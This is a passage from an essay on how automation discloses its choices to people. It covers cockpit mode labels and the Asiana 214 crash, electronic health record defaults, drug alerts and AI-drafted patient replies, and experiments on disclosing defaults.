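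The green box does not seem to attract many glances. A pilot whose glances at the annunciator last 0.40 seconds each and take up 2.5% of the flight looks at it about once every 16 seconds. If those glances came at random, the pilot would look at the annunciator within 10 seconds of 46% of mode changes, which is almost exactly what Björklund and colleagues observed. Within 20 seconds, random glances would have caught 71% of the changes, but the pilots had looked at only 60%. The two experiments used different aircraft and flights, so the close match at 10 seconds may be a coincidence. Still, if the box reliably drew pilots' attention, the observed figure should have been much higher.

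Pilots can look more often than this. Dill and Young recorded ten crews flying approaches in a NASA research simulator. The pilot flying looked at the annunciator every 9.5 seconds on average, and the monitoring pilot every 4.1 seconds. Approaches are short and busy, and crews have more reason to expect mode changes during them than in the middle of a long flight.

Rosenkrans also quotes Boorman and Mumaw as saying that, according to "Boeing research", 30 to 40% of mode changes go undetected despite the green box. They do not name an experiment, but the most likely source is the 747-400 study, because Mumaw worked on it and had finished collecting its data by February 2000. If so, the Boeing figure does not independently confirm the 2007 results. "Undetected" is also a stronger claim than eye-tracking data can support.

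### Looking, noticing and understanding

An eye tracker shows where a person is looking, which is only part of noticing something. Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why looking and noticing can differ in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*. A pilot may look at a display while thinking about his holiday or listening to a complicated instruction on the radio. People can also look straight at something unexpected and fail to see it. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half of the viewers who were following the action in a video did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. Pilots can also notice some changes from the corner of the eye, without looking directly at them.

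In one event in the 747-400 experiment, most of the pilots who looked at the mode label did not correct the mode. The experimenters had the pilots enter a new cruising altitude, which put the automation into a mode called VNAV ALT. To descend on time, the pilots had to return it to another mode, VNAV PTH, and four of the 20 did. Mumaw and Billman report that nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing, so seven apparently never looked at it. Assuming the four who corrected the mode had also read the label, 13 pilots looked at it and fewer than a third of them acted.

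Mumaw and Billman allow for two explanations. One is that some of the nine may have noticed "VNAV" (the vertical navigation system) but not the rest of the label. This is plausible given an earlier study in which Diez and colleagues interrupted five 777 pilots during simulated flights and asked what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered height and speed well, but could often report only that some mode was engaged, not which one. They had particular trouble with the variants of VNAV.

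Other pilots may have read the whole label without knowing that the aircraft would stay level. Many of those who failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why the aircraft had stayed level. Boeing's researchers had found that some pilots wrongly believed every vertical navigation mode took its target height from the flight plan. Mumaw attributed gaps like this to training that taught pilots how to operate the automation but left them to work out on the job why and when to use each mode. That is hard to do because a complex system can seem inconsistent to someone who does not know its rules.

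The remedy depends on this distinction. A brighter box might have helped the seven pilots who did not look, and a more distinctive label might have helped anyone who misread it. Neither would have helped much if a pilot knew the mode was VNAV ALT but did not know what it would do at the planned descent point.

The experimenters also displayed false mode labels three times, twice for pitch and once for the autothrottle. The labels were wrong for that stage of the flight, but the aircraft behaved normally. Between 10 and 12 pilots looked at each label, and only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that anything was wrong. This is weaker evidence than the VNAV ALT event, because a pilot who sees an odd label while speed and height are correct can reasonably carry on, and one who says nothing may still have noticed it.

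Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend combining eye tracking with other measures. Researchers can hide the display for a moment and ask what it showed, or test afterwards whether the pilot knows what each mode does. They think the best single measure may be whether the pilot takes the right control action at the right time, because a pilot who does has probably noticed and understood the change. But if the pilot does nothing, researchers need the other measures to find out why.

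Pilots who ignore the annunciator may notice an automation error too late. The case for ignoring it is that pilots mostly watch what Sarter calls raw data, such as speed, height and attitude, which keep an aircraft safe and will eventually show the error whatever the label. In the VNAV ALT event, however, the height stayed correct until the descent should have begun. In a 1995 simulator experiment that Rosenkrans mentions, researchers caused vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, with the normal labels on the annunciator. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path, so watching the raw data had not been enough to prevent it.

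### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people suffered serious injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). An instructor was supervising the pilot flying and acting as the monitoring pilot, while a third pilot observed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilot flying was stressed about making a visual approach without a glideslope, the radio signal that marks the correct descent path, which he had never attempted in a real 777.

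The aircraft was too high as it neared the airport. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, which flies the aircraft towards the altitude the crew has set. But the crew had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was by then below 2,000 feet. *Operational Factors*, a set of NTSB slides, and *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, an entry from the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, together describe this sequence.

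| What the pilot flying did | What the automation did | Autothrottle label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continued the approach, too high | Controlled the speed with the autothrottle | SPD |
| Selected flight level change to descend faster | Began to climb towards 3,000 feet | THR |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle | Stopped controlling the speed | HOLD |

None of the three pilots noticed the change to HOLD. The pilot flying had not called out his selection of flight level change, and the instructor was setting the flaps just afterward. With the engines at idle and nothing controlling the airspeed, the aircraft slowed to an unsafe speed. The airspeed was on the same display as the annunciator, but the crew did not monitor it adequately either. They started to abandon the landing too late.

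The NTSB concluded that the pilot flying had switched off automatic speed control unintentionally, so he presumably thought the autothrottle was still maintaining the speed. Even if he had read the HOLD label in the autothrottle column, he might not have realized his mistake. HOLD there means that the autothrottle is leaving the levers where they are and letting the speed change, whereas HDG HOLD in the roll column means that the autopilot is maintaining the heading. A pilot who did not know the difference could easily think HOLD meant that the autothrottle was maintaining the speed.

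The NTSB put the crew's mistakes first in its statement of probable cause, which the Flight Safety Foundation quotes: mismanaging the descent, switching off speed control, failing to monitor the speed, and abandoning the landing too late. The contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately, as well as the instructor's poor supervision and the crew's fatigue. Asiana put more of the blame on the design. GBH (2014) reported in *NTSB* that the airline argued the autothrottle should have kept maintaining the proper speed in HOLD mode.

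Both views have some merit. The speed was clearly visible, and watching it is among a pilot's most basic duties, so Jovchevski and colleagues' charge that professionals who fail to check are negligent partly applies here. But the crew could not have learned from the word HOLD alone that they needed to watch the speed more closely than usual.

The NTSB made 27 recommendations to the FAA, Asiana, Boeing and others. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014), the most important included better training in the use of Boeing's automatic throttles and reviews to help the company refine them. The NTSB also recommended more manual flying for Asiana's pilots and a review of how the FAA certifies such designs. ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco* reports that the NTSB also asked for an alert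 that would warn of low energy, meaning too little speed or height, and take account of the stage of flight. Such an alert could warn a crew that had not noticed or understood the mode change behind the danger, but only once the aircraft was already low or slow.

### Borders, call-outs and plainer labels

Li and colleagues tried putting the information where pilots already look. Their display adds a green border around the speed, height or heading whenever the automation is controlling it, and keeps the ordinary labels above. Twenty participants, with 40 to 11,000 hours of flying experience, watched recordings of a simulated 777 approach to London Gatwick with and without the borders. They had to call out every change of mode label, every 10-knot change in speed and every 100-foot change in height.

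On average, participants called out 3.5 mode changes with the ordinary display and 4.8 with the borders, or 37% more. They rated the task's mental demand at 51 out of 100 with the borders and 58 without. Their individual fixations were also shorter with the borders, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that they processed the information faster.

This is a good result for noticing mode changes, but the experiment probably overstates the benefit in a real cockpit. The participants knew that changes were coming and had been told to report them, whereas the usual problem is an unexpected change. They also had to report only that the text had changed, so the experiment does not show whether they understood the new mode better. Li and colleagues warn that a prominent cue can distract pilots from other information, and that pilots used to the old display might misread the new one.

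A border might have made HOLD easier to understand at San Francisco, since its absence would have meant that nothing was controlling the speed. But the crew would have had to notice that the border had disappeared, which may be easier to miss on a busy screen than something lighting up.

Airlines have relied more on procedures. The Flight Safety Foundation advises pilots to monitor the annunciator and call out all mode changes. A call-out can alert the other pilot, and having to make one gives a pilot a reason to look. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) points out that airlines had for years required monitoring pilots to call out altitudes, yet accidents from poor monitoring continued, including the one at San Francisco. Call-outs therefore do not solve the problem, but nobody knows how many accidents they have prevented.

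Overloaded pilots are also likely to skip call-outs, as the pilot flying did at San Francisco. Even a reliable call-out of "VNAV ALT" would not have alerted the pilots in the 747-400 experiment that they were about to miss their descent. It might have started a useful conversation if one of the two pilots knew what the mode meant.

Rosenkrans describes a future cockpit design in which Boeing's researchers replaced mode names with words for what the aircraft will do, such as CLIMB or LEFT TURN, and reduced the number of modes to seven. Pilots would no longer have to memorise each mode's rules to predict the flight path. On the same principle, the autothrottle label at San Francisco could have read "SPEED NOT CONTROLLED". Rosenkrans gives no figures on whether pilots made fewer errors with Boeing's design, so the main support for it is the earlier finding that many pilots look at a mode label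 and still do not know what will happen.

Plainer words may also have limits. CLIMB describes what the aircraft is doing now, but VNAV ALT caused trouble because of what the mode would fail to do later. A label that covered every consequence would be too long to read in 0.40 seconds. Designers would have to decide which consequence mattered most at each stage of flight, and a label that left out the important one could mislead pilots more than an obscure code does.

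Engineers can also look for surprising mode changes before pilots encounter them. A team from NASA's Langley Research Center and the avionics company Rockwell Collins built a software model of a regional jet's guidance system and used mathematical methods to explore its possible combinations of modes and inputs. Even a partial analysis of a simplified version revealed hidden modes, pilot inputs that had no effect, unintended side effects and missing feedback about the current mode. Designers can remove some of these problems, so pilots have fewer changes to notice and fewer rules to remember.

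## Pre-filled values and alerts in electronic health records

Doctors order drugs and tests through an electronic health record, the digital file of a patient's history and treatment. A drug order needs a dose, a route into the body, a start time and a duration, and the software often fills in some of these before the doctor types anything. A dose the software filled in can look exactly like one a doctor typed, whereas an airliner's display labels the current mode and marks a change with a green box.

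Hospitals set default values to save time and make care more uniform. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency that collects reports of medical errors, gives the example of a healthy patient who needs a painkiller after surgery. The order opens with the drug, dose and method of delivery that the hospital has already chosen for that type of operation. Default times help coordinate staff, and an automatic stop ends a drug order after a set period unless someone renews it.

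Software can set a value in a patient's record that nobody chose for her. A doctor may leave a pre-filled dose unchanged, or leave a field blank for the system to fill. The software may also replace a value that someone entered. Sparnon and Marella (2012), in *The Role of the Electronic Health Record in Patient Safety Events*, describe a pharmacist who entered the correct start date for Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots. The connection between the pharmacy's system and the nurses' system moved the start to the next day. A nurse signed off the order without checking the date, and the patient missed a dose. Overwriting is particularly hard to guard against because the person who entered the value has good reason to think it will stay as entered.

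### Errors that hospitals reported

In 2013 the Pennsylvania agency published an analysis of incident reports about default values. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, the agency's analysts started with 1,249 reports from June 2004 to February 2013. They found 487 that contained the word "default" and confirmed that 324 concerned default values in the software. Of these, 200 described a drug or test at the wrong time, 71 a wrong dose, and 28 an automatic stop that ended treatment inappropriately.

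Hospitals classed 314 of the errors as harmless and six as unsafe conditions. The other four caused temporary harm. One patient received too much muscle relaxant because somebody accepted the default dose, and another received an extra dose of morphine because the default time was too soon after the previous dose. The remaining two patients needed to be admitted to hospital or stay longer.

*Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks*, a 2013 article for hospital risk managers, quotes the reports on those last two patients. One patient's antibiotic order was set by default to stop after 48 hours. Nobody renewed it, and the patient went without antibiotics until a temperature of 102.3°F (39.1°C) on the third day led staff to call a doctor. The other patient needed an antidiuretic, but a pre-ticked box on the order form assigned the drug to respiratory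 therapists, who did not give it at that hospital. The patient missed five doses before a doctor asked the nurse why sodium levels were still rising.

In both cases staff traced the problem to a default only after noticing that the patient was getting worse. The ticked box was visible, and the nurses' medication record repeated that the drug was for respiratory therapy, which gave nurses a reason to think that someone else was dealing with it. A blank field would probably have been safer, because a nurse would have had to ask who was responsible.

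The reports include only errors that somebody noticed, so the high share of harmless errors is less reassuring than it looks. Searching for the word "default" probably excluded more errors, since a nurse who found a wrong dose without knowing its source had no reason to use the word. Sparnon and Marella write that frontline staff usually recognise their own slips but rarely know enough to suspect a technical fault. The reports also cannot show whether defaults do more harm than good. Rishi Agrawal, a paediatrician at La Rabida Children's Hospital in Chicago, points out in *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks* that nobody counted how often the same systems prevented an error.

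It is also unclear how most of the wrong values got into the orders. In their earlier analysis, Sparnon and Marella found 221 problems in which the system had inserted a default after a person had entered something, and 70 in which a person had failed to change a default. In the 2013 analysis, failure to change the default was instead the most common source, accounting for 128 of the 168 reports that indicated one. Another 19 involved an overwritten entry, and 16 involved a blank that the system had filled. Both analyses used the same database over mostly the same years, so the difference probably comes from how the analysts sorted brief accounts. The source of the error affects the remedy, because telling doctors to check the form more carefully does not stop a value from changing after they have closed it.

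The agency recommended that hospitals review their defaults regularly and check that the software clearly displays the time a user has selected. It also suggested checking whether users can easily tell their own entries from the system's, which is a modest form of disclosure. La Rabida went further and stopped pre-selecting drugs. Its order forms list common ones, but a doctor has to tick each drug and usually edit the details. The drawback is the extra clicking, and Agrawal also warns that when software requires too many clicks, doctors are tempted to accept whatever is already there.

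Pharmacists catch some of the errors that remain. In interviews reported in *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, one hospital doctor's personal estimate was that 30 to 40% of pharmacists' messages were about doses that differed from the system's standard one. According to the interviews, the problem is worst when patients arrive at a hospital and doctors record the drugs they already take. The standard dose of a statin, for example, may not be the dose a patient takes at home.

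### The default number of opioid tablets

Studies of opioid painkillers directly measure how much a default influences ordinary decisions, which is hard to learn from incident reports of defaults that went wrong. Every prescription states a number of tablets. Prescribing too many can lead to addiction or leave spare tablets in the house, while prescribing too few can leave a patient in pain.

Until January 2014, one emergency department's software pre-filled the quantity on prescriptions as 20 tablets. The hospital then removed the number without telling the doctors. *By Default* (Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) compared about 6,500 prescriptions from before and after the change. The share for exactly 20 tablets fell from 50% to 23%, and the share for fewer than 20 rose from 43% to 68%. The doctors could always type another number, so about a quarter of the patients may have received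 20 tablets only because the software suggested it.

*Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities* reports on two emergency departments where clinicians had been typing in the number of opioid tablets to prescribe. After the departments introduced a default of 10 tablets, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%.

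Some clinicians keep prescribing the default amount after a hospital removes the default. When a hospital in Memphis removed its default of 20 opioid tablets in 2018, the average prescription fell from 18.2 to 15.4 tablets, according to *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026). Emergency doctors and senior surgeons prescribed about five fewer tablets, but trainee surgeons barely changed. Lord and colleagues suspect that this reflects habits shaped by the default rather than patients' needs, because the senior surgeons were treating similar people. If so, hospitals cannot fully undo the effects of a bad default by deleting it.

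All of these are before-and-after comparisons, and American doctors were becoming more cautious about opioids anyway. A randomised trial can separate the effect of the default from that trend. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, randomly divided 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments in the Bronx into two groups. One group got a default of 10 tablets, which clinicians could change. The other kept its existing settings, typically 30 tablets or a blank. The trial covered 21,331 patients with new prescriptions.

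| | Default of 10 tablets | Existing defaults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer, before | 38.3% | 28.4% |
| Prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer, after | 54.1% | 36.0% |
| Average number of tablets, before | 32.2 | 45.1 |
| Average number of tablets, after | 25.3 | 34.7 |
| Patients prescribed more opioids within 30 days, after | 12.2% | 12.3% |

The share of small prescriptions rose by 15.8 percentage points at sites with the new default and by 7.6 points at sites without it, so nearly half the increase would probably have happened anyway. After adjusting for differences between sites, prescribers and patients, Bachhuber and colleagues estimate that the default raised the share by 7.6 points and cut the average prescription by 2.1 tablets. The tablet estimate depends on the adjustment, since the unadjusted average fell more at the sites without the new default.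 The result for small prescriptions is more reliable because a few very large prescriptions cannot distort it.

Patients at the sites with the lower default did not return for more opioids or visit a hospital significantly more often. But in an exploratory analysis, the lower default increased repeat prescriptions by 4.8 points more for the most tightly controlled drugs in the trial than for the others, and emergency visits by 1.7 points more. Ten tablets may have been too few for some patients prescribed those drugs.

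*Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns* (Montoy, Coralic and colleagues, 2020) randomised the default number of tablets in two emergency departments. Each extra tablet in the default was associated with 0.19 more tablets prescribed, so raising the default from 10 to 20 would add about two tablets per prescription on average. According to the medical news site HCPLive, 76.4% of prescriptions were for 12 tablets or fewer when the default was 12, a higher share than with any other default. The small average effect is compatible with the large shifts at particular numbers if many clinicians type their own quantity and the rest accept the default.

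The clinicians in that study did not know about the experiment or the changed defaults (Healio, *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices*, 2020). Researchers have often withheld this information, partly because they feared that clinicians who knew would deliberately override the new number. Johnson, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested an announced change in *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed*. Their department informed staff in two emails and at two meetings, then cut the default from 20 tablets to 12. The average prescription fell from 14 tablets to 12.

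This study had no comparison group, and the trial in the Bronx shows how much prescribing can fall on its own. An email sent some weeks earlier is also a weaker disclosure than a note on the order form. Still, the announcement did not provoke the rebellion other researchers had feared, which weakens the practical case for secrecy.

The opioid studies show that a default can help patients even when the people using it don't know about it. But the old default of 20 tablets was also undisclosed, and it apparently pushed prescriptions up for years. The benefit came from somebody choosing a better number. A clinician who knows the number has changed can also object more easily if it is too low for her patients.

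### Messages drafted by AI

Record systems can now pre-fill whole messages. When a patient writes to a clinic, an AI model drafts a reply, which a clinician can edit and send, or discard. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. In live trials, clinicians made little use of the drafts, and nearly all needed editing. Many clinicians felt the drafts lightened their work, but measurements of time saved were inconsistent.

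Drafted replies seem to influence clinicians less than pre-filled tablet quantities do, perhaps because a poor paragraph is easier to spot than a poor number. But even clinicians who edit drafts often may miss important errors. A doctor may shorten a reply and soften its tone but overlook a missing warning about a drug. To measure this, experimenters would have to plant known errors in drafts and count how many remained in the replies clinicians sent. The live trials often used GPT-4, an older model. If newer models produce drafts that rarely need changes, clinicians may read them less closely, much as people in the flight simulations missed more failures when the automation performed steadily.

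Drafts can also rest on assumptions that the text doesn't state. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Tse and colleagues with messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. Parents and other adults sometimes write from these accounts, and GPT-4 recognised this in 76% of the relevant messages. Fewer than 1% of its replies disclosed confidential information that nobody had requested, but a reply meant for a teenager may still be unsuitable for a parent.

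A label saying that AI wrote the draft would not help with this, because a clinician who opens an AI draft already knows where it came from. The label might inform patients, since even professionals have trouble telling AI replies from doctors' replies. In an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in the same review, participants correctly identified replies by GPT-3.5 73% of the time and replies by doctors only half the time. A standing reminder to edit would probably work no better than the "Verify" prompt that Skitka attached to every directive. A note such as "This reply assumes that the patient wrote the message" would give the clinician something specific to compare with the record.

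### Why doctors dismiss drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have long experience with notes that appear during a task. When a doctor orders a drug, the software can warn her that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug or that the dose is too high. She can change the order or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a list.

Doctors override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020. The reason they gave most often was that they would monitor the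 patient as recommended.

A high override rate does not by itself show carelessness. In a study of outpatients by Nanji and colleagues, which Poly and colleagues include, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. If the reviewed overrides were typical, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 6% of allergy alerts and 69% of kidney alerts. The two types of alert would have seemed to work equally well from their override rates alone.

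Poly and colleagues name frequent, clinically irrelevant alerts as one of the main reasons for inappropriate overrides. This is alert fatigue, and simple arithmetic shows how it can make extra warnings harmful. Suppose a doctor gets 10 alerts a week, of which five point to a real danger, and she acts on 80% of the real ones. She prevents four errors. The hospital then adds 90 alerts, of which another five point to a real danger. If the flood of warnings reduces the share she acts on to 30%, she prevents three errors out of ten. The software now discloses twice as many dangers and she avoids fewer of them. In general, extra alerts prevent more errors only if

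h₂ × n₂ > h₁ × n₁

where n is the number of real dangers that the alerts point to and h the share of them that the doctor acts on, before (1) and after (2) the change. In the example, the extra alerts pay off only if she still acts on more than 40% of the real dangers. Even then they would take up time she could spend on patients.

### Whether better aim solves the problem

More disclosure is not always better, because a doctor's attention to one alert depends on what the others have been like. Each alert gives her another chance to catch an error, and she can ignore the ones she does not need, but irrelevant alerts may lead her to ignore useful ones too. Defenders of alerts can reply that the problem is careless targeting, and that doctors would respond well to a few relevant warnings.

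Some evidence supports this reply. Primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals removed unimportant interaction alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that clinicians accepted 40% of the 24,849 remaining alerts over three years, compared with about 8% in Medina. The comparison is loose, because one figure comes from American primary care and the other from a Saudi hospital's inpatients. A serious problem also remained after the alerts were removed. Reviewers sampled 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and found 32% inappropriate. Of the inappropriate overrides, 34 put patients at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and 26 at risk of heart damage.

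Choosing which alerts to drop is hard. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with types that doctors usually override for good reason, including allergy alerts. But the one report of significant harm among the 3,099 that Sparnon and Marella analysed involved a patient with a penicillin allergy who received ampicillin, a related antibiotic, and went into shock. Staff had recorded the allergy, but nobody had linked it to the pharmacy's drug dictionary. By the checking rule, an alert that is almost always irrelevant can still be worth reading if missing a relevant one could kill someone.

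Doctors' reasons for overriding warnings could help designers choose more precisely which ones to show. A common reason is that the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction. If the record confirms this, the software could drop the warning for that patient and keep it for everyone else. Software can also use hard stops, which a doctor cannot simply click past. Poly and colleagues think these could reduce inappropriate overrides but advise hospitals to use them sparingly. A mistaken hard stop can delay treatment a patient needs, and too many hard stops would bring back the original problem, as too many approval prompts would in AI coding tools.

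So the reply is largely right, but it is inconsistent with the claim that more disclosure is always better, because aiming alerts well means showing fewer of them. Switching off a warning also creates a new silent choice. A doctor who sees no alert may assume that the software checked the order and found nothing wrong. She could then make an omission error, as Skitka's students did when their aid gave no warning. A hospital can reduce this risk by telling doctors which types of interaction the software no longer checks, and by having pharmacists review what happens to patients after the change.

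## Experiments that tell people a default was set for them

The emergency department that announced its lower opioid default could not measure what difference the announcement made. Behavioural researchers have studied the effect of telling people about a default in randomised experiments, mostly with students and online volunteers. They give people a form with some options already selected and vary which ones. The default effect is the difference between the choices of people given opposite defaults. If telling people about the default frees them from it, this difference should shrink.

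### How large the default effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual choices vary. When the choice was yes or no, uptake rose by about 27 percentage points.

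Individual results varied widely. Defaults had a significant positive effect in 46 of the 58 sets and no significant effect in ten, and they backfired in two. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices. The average is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular default. The opioid default in the Bronx trial, for example, had a much smaller effect than the average.

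Averages like this can also be too high because journals are more likely to publish experiments that found an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. They advise caution because one of their tests can mislead when results vary this much.

A later dispute concerned nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented while leaving every option open and barely altering the incentives. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) estimated the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. They used 447 effects from 212 publications, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), and reported moderate publication bias. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) considered the bias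 severe. Correcting for it reduced the average to 0.04, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.14.

The correction was less damaging for nudges that change the structure of a choice, as a default does. Their average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range of 0 to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence for them undecided. The research blog Data Colada objected to averaging such different nudges. In their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles, Maier's team agreed that the variety was an important issue.

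Data Colada's objection seems right to me about design, because someone deciding whether to pre-tick a box for users learns little from an average that also covers reminders and labels. The correction is still a good reason to expect a new default to have a smaller effect than the published average. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reached a similarly negative conclusion about climate measures after adjusting for publication bias, though their result isn't specific to defaults.

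### Three causes and what they predict

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep defaults. Keeping a default takes less effort than switching. People may also read it as a recommendation, assuming that whoever set it thought it was the best option. Finally, they may treat it as something they already have, so switching feels like a loss, and losses tend to weigh more heavily than equal gains.

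The effect of disclosing a default should depend on why people keep it. If they keep it to avoid the effort of switching, a notice should change little, because switching takes just as much work as before. It would help only those who hadn't realised they could switch. If they read the default as a recommendation, the effect depends on what they learn about its source. Learning that a computer picked it at random should weaken the default's influence, while learning that an expert picked it for their benefit could strengthen it. If they treat the default as already theirs, a notice should again do little, because they still compare every alternative with it.

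Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how much each study's default looked like a recommendation, how much it looked like the status quo, and how much effort it took to change. Defaults that scored higher on the first two had larger effects, but effort made no significant difference, perhaps because experimenters seldom make switching hard. Institutions sometimes do, as when Chile, which had let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, began to require a notarised statement.

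### Telling people before or after they choose

In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers to complete a hypothetical advance directive, which records the treatments a person would want if she were too ill to say. The participants averaged about 50 years old. The paper gives their number as both 758 and 1,027.

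The form listed five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube. Some participants got a form with answers favouring comfort already ticked, and others got one with answers favouring prolonging life already ticked. A notice explained what a default is, that two groups had opposite answers ticked, and how to change an answer by ticking another and initialling it. Some participants read the notice before filling in the form, and the rest read it afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked.

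| Share of answers that chose comfort | Comfort default | Life-prolonging default | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First form, not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues stress that the default effect survived disclosure, but the gap was about two-fifths smaller among people who read the notice first. That is a substantial reduction if it is real, though they say only that the notice "may have weakened" the default. Among people who read the notice first, the remaining effect was statistically significant for the average of the five treatments, but for only one of them individually.

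This notice also told participants that others had the opposite answers ticked, which ruled out reading the default as a recommendation. That could explain the whole reduction. The second form gives evidence about the other causes. Everyone had to answer every question again, so changing an answer took no extra work, yet an 11-point gap remained. People may have come to see the matter from the default's side, or they may have repeated their earlier answers to be consistent or to avoid thinking again.

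### Notices that reveal the intention

A notice might fail because it discloses a default without explaining how the default sways people. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, tested fuller notices in seven experiments. In the main scenario, people imagined renting an apartment with 14 optional upgrades, each changing the monthly rent by 2 to 10 dollars. The landlord either included all the upgrades by default and let tenants remove them, or included none and let tenants add them.

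Before choosing, some participants read a notice about the default. In the opt-out group, the notice explained that people are more likely to accept upgrades when they have to opt out, and that the landlord had used this format to nudge them towards better fittings and higher rent. The opt-in group's notice gave the corresponding explanation. Among all 779 participants, those who had to opt out kept 8.8 upgrades on average, and those who had to opt in added 4.5. The notice did not significantly change that gap.

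In another experiment, 817 people learned that the landlord wanted them to choose energy-saving upgrades, either to help the environment or to get a tax break. He explained the purpose of the default to some before they chose and to others afterwards. The gap was 5.7 upgrades overall, and neither an early explanation nor a selfish motive reduced it significantly.

Some of the experiments had small but real consequences for participants. Online workers took on more paid surveys when they had to opt out of them, whether or not they had read a notice about the default. At a university stand giving away hot chocolate, everyone took whipped cream when it was the default, and 6% did when it was not. With a sign explaining the default and its purpose, the figures were 90% and 2%.

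In the first of those experiments, 95% of participants could say afterwards which amenities the apartment default included, so they had noticed it. They also took in the notice. With it, they rated the landlord's approach as fairer (5.6 out of 7, against 5.3 without it) and chose fewer premium upgrades (4.9 instead of 6.1). But they chose fewer whichever default they were given. The notice seems to have made them warier of what the landlord was selling without freeing them from the default's influence.

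Steffel and colleagues conclude that people lack the ability to correct for a default, not just the motivation. They reason that a selfish landlord should have made people scrutinise the choice, which should have reduced the gap. Their explanation is that people look for reasons to keep the default before they look for reasons to switch, and the reasons that come first carry more weight. Telling people about the bias doesn't change this order.

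The argument is plausible, but the stakes were too low to settle it. Most participants earned 15 cents for furnishing an imaginary apartment. They lost almost nothing by choosing wrongly, so under the checking rule a notice gave them little reason to reconsider. A tenant actually paying the higher rent every month might react differently.

### Notices about a donation

In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave each of 214 students in Rotterdam 10 euros and asked how much of it they wanted to give to a fund that buys and retires carbon emission licences. One group typed in an amount. The other four saw a button for the default of 8 euros and another for choosing a different amount, and three of those groups also saw a notice on the same screen. One notice said that the default "might have an influence on your decision". Another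 said that the default was meant to encourage higher contributions to climate protection, and the third combined the two messages.

Bruns and colleagues found that the default raised contributions and that none of the notices significantly changed its effect. They had expected the notice about influence to make people resist and the notice about purpose to make them give more. People who are generally prone to resist pressure did not respond differently to the notices either. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2016, the researchers called the result for the notice about influence "somewhat inconclusive".

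This is weak evidence that notices make no difference. With about 43 students in each group, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was at least roughly 0.6 standard deviations, nearly as large as the average default effect. A notice could have halved the default effect without the experiment detecting it.

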